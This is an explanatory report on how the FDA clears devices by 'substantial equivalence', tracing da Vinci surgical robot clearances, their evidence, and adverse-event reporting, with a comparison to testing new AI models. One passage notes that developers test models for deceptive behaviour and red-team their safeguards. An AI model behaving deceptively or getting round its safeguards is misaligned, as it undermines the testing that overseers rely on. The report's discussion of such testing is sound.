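# Surgical Robots, the FDA's Equivalence Pathway and the Approval of AI Models

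## What does it mean to clear a device because it resembles an older one?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. For most devices that need its review, the maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the "predicate", rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it grants a 510(k) clearance, named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a defence of the system, put the share of reviewed devices that arrive this way at about 98%. The other 2% went through premarket approval (PMA), a stricter route that requires direct evidence, or through a variant of it for small groups of patients.

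Surgical robots went through the 510(k) pathway, beginning with the da Vinci system, which the FDA cleared for general laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery in 2000. Developers now release new AI models every few months, and someone similarly has to decide how much testing a model needs when it closely resembles the one before. In this report, "approval by equivalence" means any rule or practice in either field that reduces the testing of a new product because it resembles an accepted one.

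### The 1976 law and the first predicates

Until 1976 the FDA had no general power to review devices before they went on sale. Congress changed that with the Medical Device Amendments, which became law on May 28 of that year. The law directed the agency to sort every device then on the market into one of three classes, according to how much control it would take to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The definitions, which stand in the U.S. Code under *Classification of devices intended for human use*, depend on what the agency knows about a device as well as on how dangerous it is:

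- **Class I:** General controls are enough. These include registration of the company, good manufacturing practice and a ban on misbranding. Most class I devices need no 510(k).
- **Class II:** General controls are not enough, but the FDA knows enough to add "special controls", such as performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale.
- **Class III:** The FDA lacks the information to write adequate controls, and the device either supports life, matters substantially in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Devices in this class typically need premarket approval.

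A device that reaches the market after May 28, 1976 starts in class III, however simple it is. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's main guidance on the subject, explains that a company can avoid that default by showing equivalence to a type of device on sale before that date, or to a later type that the agency has moved into class I or II. Only the first option existed initially, so the devices on sale in May 1976 became the first predicates. Most of them had a record of use but had never gone through a government review before sale. It would have made little sense to demand a full application from the maker of a new syringe while nearly identical syringes stayed on sale.

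The drafters meant substantial equivalence as a temporary bridge between newer devices and existing ones, according to O'Reilly (2019), who helped negotiate the final text. In *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, O'Reilly writes that they resisted copying the costly and complex application process for new drugs. Substantial equivalence instead became the main route to market. In 1990 Congress wrote the FDA's way of applying the test into the statute. A device that the FDA has found equivalent can itself serve as a predicate, so a chain of comparisons may run from 1976 to the present. Even some high-risk types that predate the law can still obtain clearance by comparison until the FDA issues an order requiring premarket approval for them.

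### The test, step by step

A company must file its 510(k) at least 90 days before it puts a device on sale. It must file again before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, under a regulation quoted in the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). After each filing, FDA staff work through a fixed sequence of questions.

FDA reviewers begin with the predicate, the older device to which the new one is compared. It must be legally on the market, and it cannot be one that the FDA has removed from sale or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated. A company may cite several predicates, but one must be the main basis for comparison. The FDA does not accept a "split predicate", where the company matches its device's purpose to one older device and its technology to another that serves a different purpose.

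The next consideration is intended use, meaning the device's general purpose. It is broader than the indications for use, which name the disease or condition and the patients. Indications can differ from the predicate's as long as they fall within the same general purpose. Some indications name no disease; the FDA calls these "tool type" indications and gives the example of a scalpel for cutting tissue. The agency illustrates the limit with a device already cleared to ablate (destroy) heart tissue, whose maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The hardware is similar, but the treatment requires a maze of scar lines across the upper chambers of the heart, which increases the risk of damage, and only a study of patients can show whether it works. The FDA regards that as a new intended use, so the maker cannot use the 510(k) route.

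If the purposes match, FDA staff compare materials, design, energy source and other features. If these are the same, the device is equivalent. Usually something differs, and the statute then requires that the difference not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness" and that the company show the device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The FDA defines a different question as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device.

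Two of the agency's examples fall on opposite sides of this line. In the first, a knee implant has a coating that no earlier knee implant carried. Reviewers need to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed, but they had to ask the same questions about every earlier coated knee implant, so the review continues. In the second, a laser replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos. The laser fails the test because reviewers must ask what heat does to the embryo, which they did not have to ask about the mechanical tool. The outcome seems to depend a good deal on how broadly the reviewer frames the question, since "does the tool harm the embryo?" applies to both instruments. The FDA says it rarely turns a device away at this point.

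In the last step, staff decide whether the company's test methods are acceptable for studying the differences, and then whether the resulting data show equivalence.

The FDA clears most of the devices it rules on. Its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers decisions up to June 30, 2026. By then, the agency had ruled on 3,027 submissions from fiscal year 2024 and found 2,886 of them, or 95%, equivalent to an older device. That percentage somewhat overstates the chance of clearance because it leaves out 230 submissions that companies withdrew and 195 that the FDA deleted. About 83% of all the submissions the agency accepted for review ended in clearance.

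### When the FDA asks for clinical data

Since 1997 the law has required the FDA to request only the minimum information it needs to judge equivalence, and to consider the "least burdensome" way of getting it. Reviewers therefore look first at the written description of the device, then at bench tests (such as wear, burst pressure, sterility and software validation), then at animal studies and tests of whether the body tolerates the materials. They ask for clinical data, meaning evidence from use in people, when this evidence is not enough to judge equivalence.

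The FDA does not often request clinical data for a 510(k). In 2014 it reported that its main device review office did so for less than 10% of them. That number is old, but Emergo by UL, a consultancy that advises device makers, gives a similar range of 5% to 15%.

The 2014 guidance describes three common situations: the indications for use have changed in a way that bench tests cannot assess; the technology differs significantly without raising a different question; or laboratory tests fail to reproduce how the device is used or how similar devices have failed in the clinic. One example of the first situation, in which a company proposes a minimally invasive procedure in place of an open one, is closely relevant to surgical robots. The FDA warns that the new procedure may be less effective or carry different but still serious risks, even though smaller incisions seem safer.

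The FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023) added a fourth situation, in which the predicate itself has been found to carry a new or increased risk. Resembling such a device doesn't show that the new one is safe, so the agency may want evidence from patients before it accepts the comparison. The document, still a draft on the FDA's site in early 2026, defines clinical data broadly. The

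 definition includes trials of the new device, published studies of a comparable device, registries, adverse event databases and medical records. A 510(k) can therefore contain clinical data even if no one has tested the new device on a patient.

### Clearance, De Novo and approval

The FDA "clears" a device when it finds it substantially equivalent to an older one, known as the predicate. To have a device "approved" through the PMA route, the company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other device. The FDA maintains that safety underlies both decisions, because in a 510(k) it relies in part on its earlier judgement that the predicate was reasonably safe and effective. Critics doubt that this is enough, and the Supreme Court has distinguished equivalence from safety.

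The De Novo route falls between the 510(k) and the PMA. It is for a new type of device that has low or moderate risk but no suitable predicate. Without it, such a device would stay in class III simply because it is new. The company must provide data that support reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, as in a PMA, but the device then faces lighter controls. Since 2012, companies have been able to apply directly, without first having a 510(k) rejected. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate for others.

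The money and time required differ a great deal. The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. The counts of 510(k) and De Novo filings come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, and the other figures from the agency's quarterly update.

| | 510(k) | De Novo | Premarket approval |
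|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Equivalence to a predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for a new device type | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, independent of any predicate |
| Usual evidence | Bench tests; clinical data in a minority of cases | Performance data, often clinical | Direct evidence, normally with clinical studies |
| Result | Cleared | Granted | Approved |
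| Standard fee | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Average days to decision, fiscal 2024 filings | 144 | 249 (surgical and infection control devices only) | 320 (cases without an advisory panel) |
| Filings in fiscal 2025 | 4,151 | 69 | 88 (original applications and panel-track supplements, which cover major changes) |

The De Novo average is only a rough guide because it covers just 12 decisions. The day counts also include time when the FDA was waiting for the company. The FDA had the file for about 75 of the 144 days for 510(k)s and about 171 of the 320 days for PMAs. More recent decisions have taken longer. MedTech Dive (2026) reported an analysis by the investment bank BTIG that found an average of about 156 days for 510(k)s cleared in the first half of 2026 and nearly 599 days for original PMAs, although a few outliers raised the PMA average.

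These figures exclude the months or years a company spends gathering evidence before it files. For a device that needs a clinical trial, this work is probably the larger burden, and it gives the company good reason to look for a predicate.

### Surgical robots and AI models

A surgeon operates the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, from a console a few steps from the operating table. The surgeon looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture from inside the body and moves a pair of hand controls. A computer translates those movements into smaller, steadier movements of instruments, which are held by mechanical arms and enter the patient through small incisions. An assistant at the table changes the instruments. Although the system is called a robot, it does not plan the operation or cut on its own. In ordinary laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon holds long instruments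 directly and watches a screen. The robot does the same general job, but with motors and software between the surgeon's hands and the tissue.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, has an open-ended range of uses, which makes its "intended use" much harder to define than that of a knee implant. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Before release, leading developers test how well the model performs tasks like coding and reasoning, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, how far it can act without supervision, and whether it behaves deceptively. They also have staff or outside specialists try to break its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Many publish the results in a report called a "system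 card" when they release the model. A developer can release a model by offering it to the public in an app, selling access so that other companies can build on it, or publishing its files for anyone to download. Once the files are published, nobody can reliably recall the model.

In both fields, the argument for lighter testing is that people have used an earlier product without unacceptable harm and the new one is similar, so the new one should be acceptable too. Either premise can be wrong. There may be little evidence about the earlier product, or its harms may have gone unnoticed because nobody looked hard for them. The two products may be alike in features that are easy to compare, such as materials or a score on a standard test, but differ in what causes harm, such as a surgeon's unfamiliarity with the controls or an ability the previous model lacked. Yet a regulator or developer that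 ignored similarity altogether would keep repeating the same tests and learn little from them. So when is similarity to an earlier product good evidence that a new one is safe?

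## How were surgical robots cleared, and on what evidence?

The da Vinci system is a good case to examine because Intuitive Surgical filed a short public summary with its 510(k)s that named the tests and the predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison. Intuitive ran a controlled study before the FDA let the robot cut and sew in 2000, contrary to the occasional claim that it reached American hospitals without a clinical trial. Afterward, the company supported its filings mainly with comparisons to predicates, and from 2016 it relied on studies that surgeons had published after the robot was in wide use.

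Each summary condenses a longer file, so FDA reviewers may have seen data that the summary leaves out. Where the account below gives no clinical data for a clearance, the summary lists none.

### A robot for blunt tools, 1997

The FDA first cleared Intuitive's robot on July 31, 1997, three years before the clearance usually cited as da Vinci's first. The record, *Intuitive Surgical Monarch Laparoscopic Manipulator*, uses an early name for the device and comes from Innolitics, a consultancy that keeps a searchable copy of FDA device records. Like later models, the robot had hand controls at a console, motorised arms, and instruments that hospitals could reuse a limited number of times.

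Intuitive compared its robot with a combination of five products. Two positioned equipment. AESOP, a robotic arm, holds the camera, and Endex holds instruments. The other three were simple hand tools, a fan-shaped retractor for moving organs aside and two blunt dissectors for separating tissue. The company argued that its robot could move instruments as precisely as the two positioners and affected tissue in the same way as the hand tools.

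None of the five products let a surgeon at a console work on tissue through motorised arms, so Intuitive had to show similarity by combining features from different products. This comes close to the "split predicate" that the FDA does not accept, though reviewers may have allowed it because all five were used in keyhole surgery.

The evidence came from bench tests, in which engineers checked whether the arms repeated a movement accurately, whether their position depended on the direction they had come from (hysteresis), and whether the system did its basic job. The FDA then restricted the clearance to rigid endoscopes and four instrument tips: a retractor, a blunt dissector, a Kittner dissector (another blunt tool) and a stabiliser. A surgeon could use the robot to hold and push tissue but not to cut or stitch it. This limit made bench tests a more reasonable basis for the decision, because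 a positioning error with a blunt tool is less likely to be disastrous than one with a scalpel.

### The clinical study behind the 2000 clearance

Intuitive's next major filing added scissors, scalpels, needle holders and electrocautery, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. The predicates were standard hand-held instruments and the company's own 1997 robot. In the summary, which appears in Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instruments, Intuitive Surgical Endoscopic Instrument Control System*, the company argued that the working ends were "essentially identical" to ordinary tools in size and shape. This time it also reported an "extensive prospectively randomized and concurrently controlled clinical study", but gave no figures from it.

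Bren (2000) reported in the FDA's consumer magazine that surgeons operated with the robot on 113 patients who needed gallbladder removal or surgery for severe heartburn, while 132 other patients had standard laparoscopic surgery. The results were comparable in safety and effectiveness. The robotic operations took 40 to 50 minutes longer, which Bren attributed partly to inexperience. A later FDA article, Meadows's *Robots Lend a Helping Hand to Surgeons*, reported that robotic operations took nearly twice as long as standard ones.

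Inexperience probably did slow the surgeons. Neil Ogden, who led the FDA branch for general surgery devices, told Meadows that surgeons needed 12 to 18 patients before they felt comfortable and worked as fast as with standard techniques. If eight surgeons had shared the 113 operations equally, each would have done about 14, which is within that range. The robot may therefore be faster with experienced surgeons than it was in the study. But surgeons at every hospital that bought one would go through the same learning period with their first patients.

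The FDA cleared the system on July 11, 2000, about 18 months after Intuitive prepared its summary. The cleared indications were broader than the study. They covered laparoscopic procedures "such as" gallbladder removal and Nissen fundoplication (a heartburn operation in which the surgeon wraps the top of the stomach around the gullet), so a hospital could interpret them to include other laparoscopic procedures.

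The letter also included a condition that was not in the 1997 letter. Any design change that affected the surgeon's ability to step in "personally and immediately" would count as having a major impact on the device's intended use. If a change took the surgeon out of the patient's immediate vicinity, the company would have to file a new 510(k). The surgeon needs to be close enough to switch to conventional surgery if the robot fails, which would be impossible from another city.

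In 2001 surgeons in New York used a rival robot, ZEUS, to remove the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. They saw the result of each command after an average of 155 milliseconds, and the dissection took 54 minutes without complications. Yet the FDA's condition required only another 510(k), even though a new intended use normally rules out a 510(k). This left open the possibility that a company could get a long-distance robot cleared by comparing it with a bedside one.

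### What 113 patients can rule out

A study of this size can detect common harms but not rare ones. Suppose a serious complication has a true probability *p* in each patient, and that one patient's outcome does not affect another's. The chance of seeing no such complication in *n* patients is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that remains plausible after a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

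(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

If none of the 113 robotic patients had suffered a particular complication, the data would still have been consistent with a true rate as high as 3/113, which is about 2.7%, or one patient in 38. (Solving the equation exactly gives 2.6%.) The zero is only an illustration, since neither Bren nor Intuitive's summary gives complication counts. Any actual complication would raise the upper limit. Lowering it to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a complication.

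Comparing complication rates between two groups is even harder. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 430 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. With groups of 113 and 132 patients, the chance of detecting even the larger rise was only around 30%. "Comparable" was therefore a fair description of what the surgeons saw, but the results did not rule out a moderate increase in harm.

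The study also covered only operations for gallstones and heartburn, so it could not show whether cancer patients would live as long after robotic surgery as after other surgery. The FDA did not need to know that to clear the robot for gallbladder operations, but the question became more important as Intuitive added other operations.

### More operations for the same machine, 2001 to 2005

The FDA soon cleared da Vinci for more operations. Meadows dates the clearance for general chest surgery outside the heart to March 2001, and the one for radical prostatectomy, the removal of the whole prostate, to that June. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists a clearance close to the June date, for a file that the agency received on April 3, 2001 and cleared 57 days later, on May 30. The entry does not name the operation, but it was almost certainly prostatectomy. In a June 2002 filing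 (Innolitics, *Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS1000*), Intuitive listed chest and prostate surgery among the robot's uses and cited only two clearances since July 2000. The other clearance has a file number from 2000, which is consistent with the earlier approval for chest surgery.

The June 2002 filing was for an updated model. Intuitive called it "essentially identical" to its predecessors and supported the claim with design analysis and safety tests.

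In November 2002 the FDA allowed much broader wording, without the named examples. Intuitive Surgical's *510(k) Summary* (2002) lists the indications as general laparoscopic surgery, general chest surgery outside the heart and blood vessels, and "thoracoscopically-assisted cardiotomy", in which the surgeon opens the heart with the help of a camera in the chest. The summary cites design comparison and in vitro (laboratory) testing as evidence, but it may well understate what reviewers saw. Ten centres were taking part in an FDA-approved trial of mitral valve repair with da Vinci at about that time, and Meadows reported that the lead investigator's team had completed 41 repairs without major problems. The public summary does not show whether the clearance for heart surgery rested on any patient data.

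The 2005 clearance for gynaecology shows the reasoning most clearly. In this file, Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System and Endoscopic Instruments*, the company cited thirteen earlier da Vinci clearances as predicates and changed nothing in the machine itself. It listed no clinical data. Its argument had three steps:

1. The FDA had already cleared da Vinci for a full range of surgical tasks in several specialties.
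2. Surgeons perform similar tasks in gynaecological keyhole surgery.
3. The robot's instruments resemble hand-held instruments that the FDA had already cleared for gynaecology.

Intuitive acknowledged that the "primary difference" from those hand-held tools was that a computerised robot moved the instruments. It concluded from its risk analysis and design validation that this raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The FDA agreed nine weeks after it received the file.

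This argument has some merit. Cutting and stitching take much the same skills in the pelvis as in the upper abdomen, and the surgeon still decides where to cut. The FDA also accepts "tool type" indications, and nobody expects a scalpel maker to run a trial for each operation. But the result of an operation also depends on the anatomy, the disease and the kind of surgery the robot replaces, and these differ between operations. The change from hand-held tools to a robot was also the difference that most needed testing in patients. By 2005, the only patient study in the public summaries was still the one from 2000, on gallbladder and heartburn surgery. Its 113 robotic operations were now indirectly supporting the robot's use in hysterectomies, an example of the drift that critics call predicate creep.

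### A new model without a patient study, 2014

The FDA cleared the da Vinci Xi on March 28, 2014, with the da Vinci Si as its predicate. Intuitive had rebuilt the cart that holds the arms, changed the instruments and the user interface, and made the endoscope 60% lighter so that staff could mount it on any arm. Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System, EndoWrist Instruments and Accessories* describes far more testing than any of the earlier summaries, but none of it involved human patients.

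- **Bench tests:** Engineers checked the arms, camera, software and all 24 instrument types. For nine of the types, chosen as worst cases, they put four units each through up to eight cycles of cleaning, sterilising and simulated surgery to justify a working life of five operations.
- **Cadavers:** Surgical teams set up the robot on ten bodies, and on a small pig to represent children, to see whether the arms could reach the target without colliding.
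- **Live animals:** Surgeons carried out complete operations on dogs and pigs, including bowel, kidney, womb and heart valve procedures. In five of the six studies, staff kept the animals alive for at least three weeks.
- **Simulated use:** Fifteen surgeons, from novices to veterans of more than 200 robotic cases, worked with operating room staff through routine and emergency tasks after half a day of training.

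The heart valve study compared the two models directly. Two surgeons each did two repairs with the older Si and two with the newer Xi. The operations took 67 to 93 minutes with the Si and 76 to 101 with the Xi. One dog in the Xi group died during surgery from a blocked airway. Intuitive judged the death unrelated to the device, excluded the animal and added another.

The other studies each used four animals and a single investigator. Three of the animals had spleen injuries. Two happened while the surgeon was placing a port, the tube through which an instrument enters the body. The robot's scissors caused the third, which Intuitive attributed to surgical error because the scissors were "under the command of the surgeon". The company reported no device-related adverse events in any of the studies.

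That way of assigning blame is defensible, since the arms had moved as directed, but it means very little can count as the device's fault. A surgeon directs every movement of a da Vinci instrument, so a cut in the wrong place will nearly always look like a human mistake, even if an unfamiliar view or the lack of a sense of touch contributed to it.

These tests were a sensible way to compare two closely related robots. Engineers can measure reach, grip force and wear more precisely on a bench than in a hospital, and a trial large enough to find a small difference between the Si and the Xi would have needed thousands of patients. But the tests could not provide better evidence about robotic surgery itself, so what was known about the Si, and any gaps in that knowledge, carried over to the Xi.

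### Published studies as evidence, 2016 and 2017

Intuitive then used patient data in its filings again, for three clearances that changed only the Xi's labelling, to name particular operations within specialties the FDA had already cleared. The company got this data by searching the medical literature for studies that compared da Vinci with open and ordinary laparoscopic surgery, rather than by running a new trial.

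Intuitive looked for studies of the more complex and riskier "umbrella" procedures rather than of every operation, and argued that good results there would also cover simpler ones. For gynaecology, cleared in March 2016, Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS4000* lists 21 publications on six umbrella procedures, including radical hysterectomy. Intuitive extended the findings to six others, such as the removal of cysts and of endometriosis. For urology, cleared in January 2017, Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System* lists 61 publications on prostate, kidney and bladder operations, some of them database studies with more than 100,000 patients. For the bowel and rectum, FDA (2017) lists 13 publications on two difficult rectal operations, which Intuitive extended to several others, including removal of the colon.

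Clinical studies were much better evidence than a comparison of surgical tasks, because they recorded what happened to patients. A 2010 review of simple hysterectomy found complication rates of 2.0% to 3.8% with da Vinci, 3.8% with ordinary laparoscopy and 14.5% with open surgery. Robotic operations generally took longer than open ones, without a matching rise in complications. In a 2011 study of sacrocolpopexy, a repair for prolapse, operations took 265 minutes with the robot and 199 with ordinary laparoscopy.

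But the number of publications overstates the amount of independent evidence. Ten of the 21 gynaecological papers were about myomectomy, the removal of fibroids, and nine of those supplied only figures on blood loss or transfusion. The tenth was a review whose highest and lowest figures for blood loss match those of individual papers on the same list, so Intuitive seems to have counted some patients twice. The reviews of rectal surgery also repeat each other's ranges.

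Intuitive also read the data favourably at times. In the myomectomy review, it described complication rates as comparable when they ranged from 0% to 11.1% with da Vinci and from 0.9% to 2.5% with ordinary laparoscopy. Most of the evidence was not randomised, so surgeons may have picked different patients for each method, which could bias the results in either direction. Intuitive pointed out that in one paper the laparoscopic cases had been less challenging than the robotic ones.

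These studies existed because surgeons had been using da Vinci in these specialties for years. The FDA cleared da Vinci for gynaecological surgery in 2005 with no patient data in the summary. The evidence for the 2016 label came from patients treated afterwards.

The evidence still did not show how well the robots treated cancer. The 2017 bowel clearance carries a precaution that Intuitive had shown safety and effectiveness by evaluating the robot "as a surgical tool". The evaluation did not cover survival, tumour recurrence or treatment of the underlying disease. Yet surgeons perform radical hysterectomy and the rectal operations on that label largely to treat cancer, and the FDA later issued warnings about robotic cancer surgery.

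Some lawyers thought the FDA had already begun to ask for too much. Shapiro and Mullen (2021), in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, complained that the agency had abandoned tool-type indications for new robots and was clearing them for specific uses instead. They thought it was treating the robots almost like therapies responsible for long-term results. Their objection has some force when a robot only replaces another tool in the same operation, but less when it leads surgeons to switch from open to keyhole surgery, because the patient then receives a different procedure.

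The table sets out the main da Vinci clearances. The K number is the FDA's file number.

| Date | File | What changed | Main predicates | Evidence on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | K965001 | First clearance, for four blunt tools | AESOP, Endex, a retractor and blunt dissectors | Bench tests |
| July 2000 | K990144 | Cutting, cautery and stitching | Hand-held instruments; the 1997 robot | Controlled study with 113 robotic and 132 standard patients; bench tests |
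| May 2001 | K011002 | Almost certainly prostate removal | None given in the database entry | None given in the database entry |
| June 2002 | K021036 | Updated model | Earlier da Vinci clearances | Design analysis and safety tests |
| November 2002 | K022574 | General abdominal and chest surgery; some heart surgery | Earlier da Vinci clearances | Design comparison and laboratory tests |
| April 2005 | K050404 | Gynaecology | Thirteen earlier da Vinci clearances; hand-held gynaecological instruments | Design comparison, validation and risk analysis |
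| March 2014 | K131861 | New model, the Xi | da Vinci Si | Bench, cadaver and animal tests; simulated use |
| March 2016 | K152578 | Named gynaecological operations | Xi and Si | 21 publications; earlier animal tests |
| January 2017 | K161178 | Named urological operations | Xi and Si | 61 publications |
| September 2017 | K171632 | Named bowel and rectal operations | Xi, X (a related model) and Si | 13 publications; earlier animal tests |

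### Rival robots

The FDA made the same distinction between blunt and sharp tools for da Vinci's first competitor, Computer Motion's ZEUS. It cleared ZEUS in October 2001 to hold and move tissue. Ogden told Meadows that ZEUS "isn't cleared for cutting or suturing", and the company was running clinical trials to get that clearance. At that stage, at least, the agency seems to have wanted clinical evidence before each new robot could cut and stitch, even after da Vinci's success. Innolitics lists a further clearance in March 2002 for a ZEUS model with flexible wrists.

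Da Vinci, which had entered the market based on its similarity to camera holders and hand tools, later became a basis of comparison for other companies' robots. When the FDA cleared TransEnterix's Senhance system through the 510(k) pathway, it named the da Vinci Si as the comparison for gynaecological and colorectal procedures.

More companies have since entered the field. Innolitics records a May 2025 clearance for Dexter, made by the Swiss company Distalmotion. MedTech Dive's *5 robotic surgery trends to watch in 2026* (2026) reports that Medtronic, which makes Hugo, and CMR Surgical, which makes Versius, both obtained FDA authorisations in December 2025. Johnson & Johnson then submitted its own robot, Ottava, to the FDA.

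Ottava appears to have taken the De Novo route. The FDA's classification rules, as Innolitics reproduces them, now contain special controls for an "integrated operating table-electromechanical surgical system", and such controls normally accompany a De Novo grant. The rules name no product, but the description fits Ottava, whose arms are part of the operating table.

The maker of such a system must test it clinically before sale, or combine that testing with surveillance afterwards. It must report how often surgeons abandoned the robot for another method and how often the device injured tissue, with comparison figures. The patients must be representative of those who will have the surgery. Animal tests must examine damage where the instruments enter the body if staff move the table during an operation. The company may sell only to hospitals that run its training programme, and must report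 complaints, adverse events and changes to the device to the FDA each year.

Any company that later cites the first integrated-table robot as its predicate in an ordinary 510(k) will have to meet the same controls, including a fixed minimum of clinical evidence that da Vinci's 2005 gynaecology filing did not have to meet. Even then, unless the company supplies clinical data that satisfy the agency, the label must state that the evaluation treated the robot as a surgical tool and did not cover the patient's underlying disease.

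### The 2026 draft guidance

On September 24, 2026, the FDA published a draft guidance called *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices - Premarket Submissions*, as listed in FDA's *CDRH New* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, describes a 50-page document on what the agency wants to see when a company applies. The engineering topics include:

- the stability of the system and its latency, meaning the delay between the surgeon's movement and the instrument's;
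- control of the instruments' motion and position;
- the quality of the surgeon's view;
- software, wireless technology and cybersecurity;
- sterilisation.

The draft guidance also covers clinical data, labelling and training. It applies to all types of surgical robots, including those for heart procedures (Fornell, 2026, *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots*).

A common list like this should make it harder for a company to omit a topic because its predicate never had to address it. Wireless links and cybersecurity are examples, since the early da Vinci sent commands to its arms through a cable. The draft may still change. Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the text with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in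 robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The FDA has put surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

The FDA is still collecting views on robots that act autonomously or that a surgeon operates from a distance. It scheduled a public workshop for December 2 and 3, 2026, to hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients about how to weigh the robots' benefits and risks (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026).

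Remote and autonomous robots would strain the comparison with da Vinci more than anything in da Vinci's own history. In 2000 the FDA relied on a surgeon who sat at a console a few steps from the patient and controlled every movement. Reviewers must now ask who takes over if a remote robot loses its connection, and whether an autonomous robot will choose the right place to cut. Neither question applied to da Vinci, and each raises a significant safety concern. On a strict reading, both are therefore "different questions", and the first robots of this kind should need a De Novo request or premarket approval. But a reviewer could ask more loosely whether the system controls the instruments accurately, and the comparison with da Vinci would then hold.

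## What do the adverse-event reports on surgical robots show?

Once a robot is in use, the FDA relies partly on companies and hospitals to report problems, and it publishes their reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The reports on surgical robots describe instruments that burned tissue, fragments that fell into patients and systems that shut down during surgery. The reports are a poor guide to how often these problems occur, because many go unreported and nobody files a report when an operation goes well.

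### Who has to report, and what

Manufacturers have the main duty to report adverse events. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must tell the agency within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals must report within ten working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries usually only to the manufacturer, and they don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

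rapath's *21 CFR Part 803*, an unofficial summary of the rule, defines a malfunction as any failure of a device to meet its specifications or otherwise work as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction only if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A snapped instrument cable can therefore lead to a report even if the surgeon swapped the instrument and the patient was unharmed. Usually the manufacturer decides whether another break could be dangerous. The federal rule, set out in the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, also requires the manufacturer to investigate each event and evaluate its cause.

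An adverse-event report does not prove that the device caused the harm. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report is classified as a death if the reporter believes the device was, or may have been, a factor in the death. Nobody has to verify this first, and a company can file a report while denying that its product was at fault.

The FDA also warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Some events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and MAUDE does not record how often surgeons use each device. If a hospital, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the database will hold three records of it, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Until 2019, however, the FDA let some manufacturers file summary reports that it kept outside MAUDE.

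The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × true rate of harm × share of harm that someone reports

The invented figures below show what can happen when they change.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| True injuries per 100,000 operations | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Share reported | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Reports | 80 | 320 | 480 |
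| Reports per 100,000 operations | 80 | 80 | 120 |

Reports quadruple between the first and second years, although the operation is exactly as safe as before. In the third year surgery becomes safer, but both the number and rate of reports rise because people report a larger share of injuries. Dividing reports by the number of operations corrects for growth in operations, but not for changes in the share of injuries reported.

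### Fourteen years of reports

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest study of the robot reports. The researchers searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for the names of surgical robots and their makers, then removed duplicates. Much of the useful information was in free text, so they wrote software to extract it using dictionaries of complications, operations, instruments and faults, and grammatical rules that could, for example, recognise when a reporter had written that a patient was *not* injured. They checked the software's output by hand.

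The researchers found 10,624 events, 98% of them reported by manufacturers and distributors. These included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions; the rest had another label or none. Their software also identified 160 events in which a patient was injured but the reporter filed the event as a malfunction or "other". American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period, so there was roughly one report for every 164 operations.

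The researchers sorted the faults as follows. One event can appear in more than one row.

| Fault | Reports | Share of all events | Filed as injuries | Filed as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved without a command or did not respond | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 |
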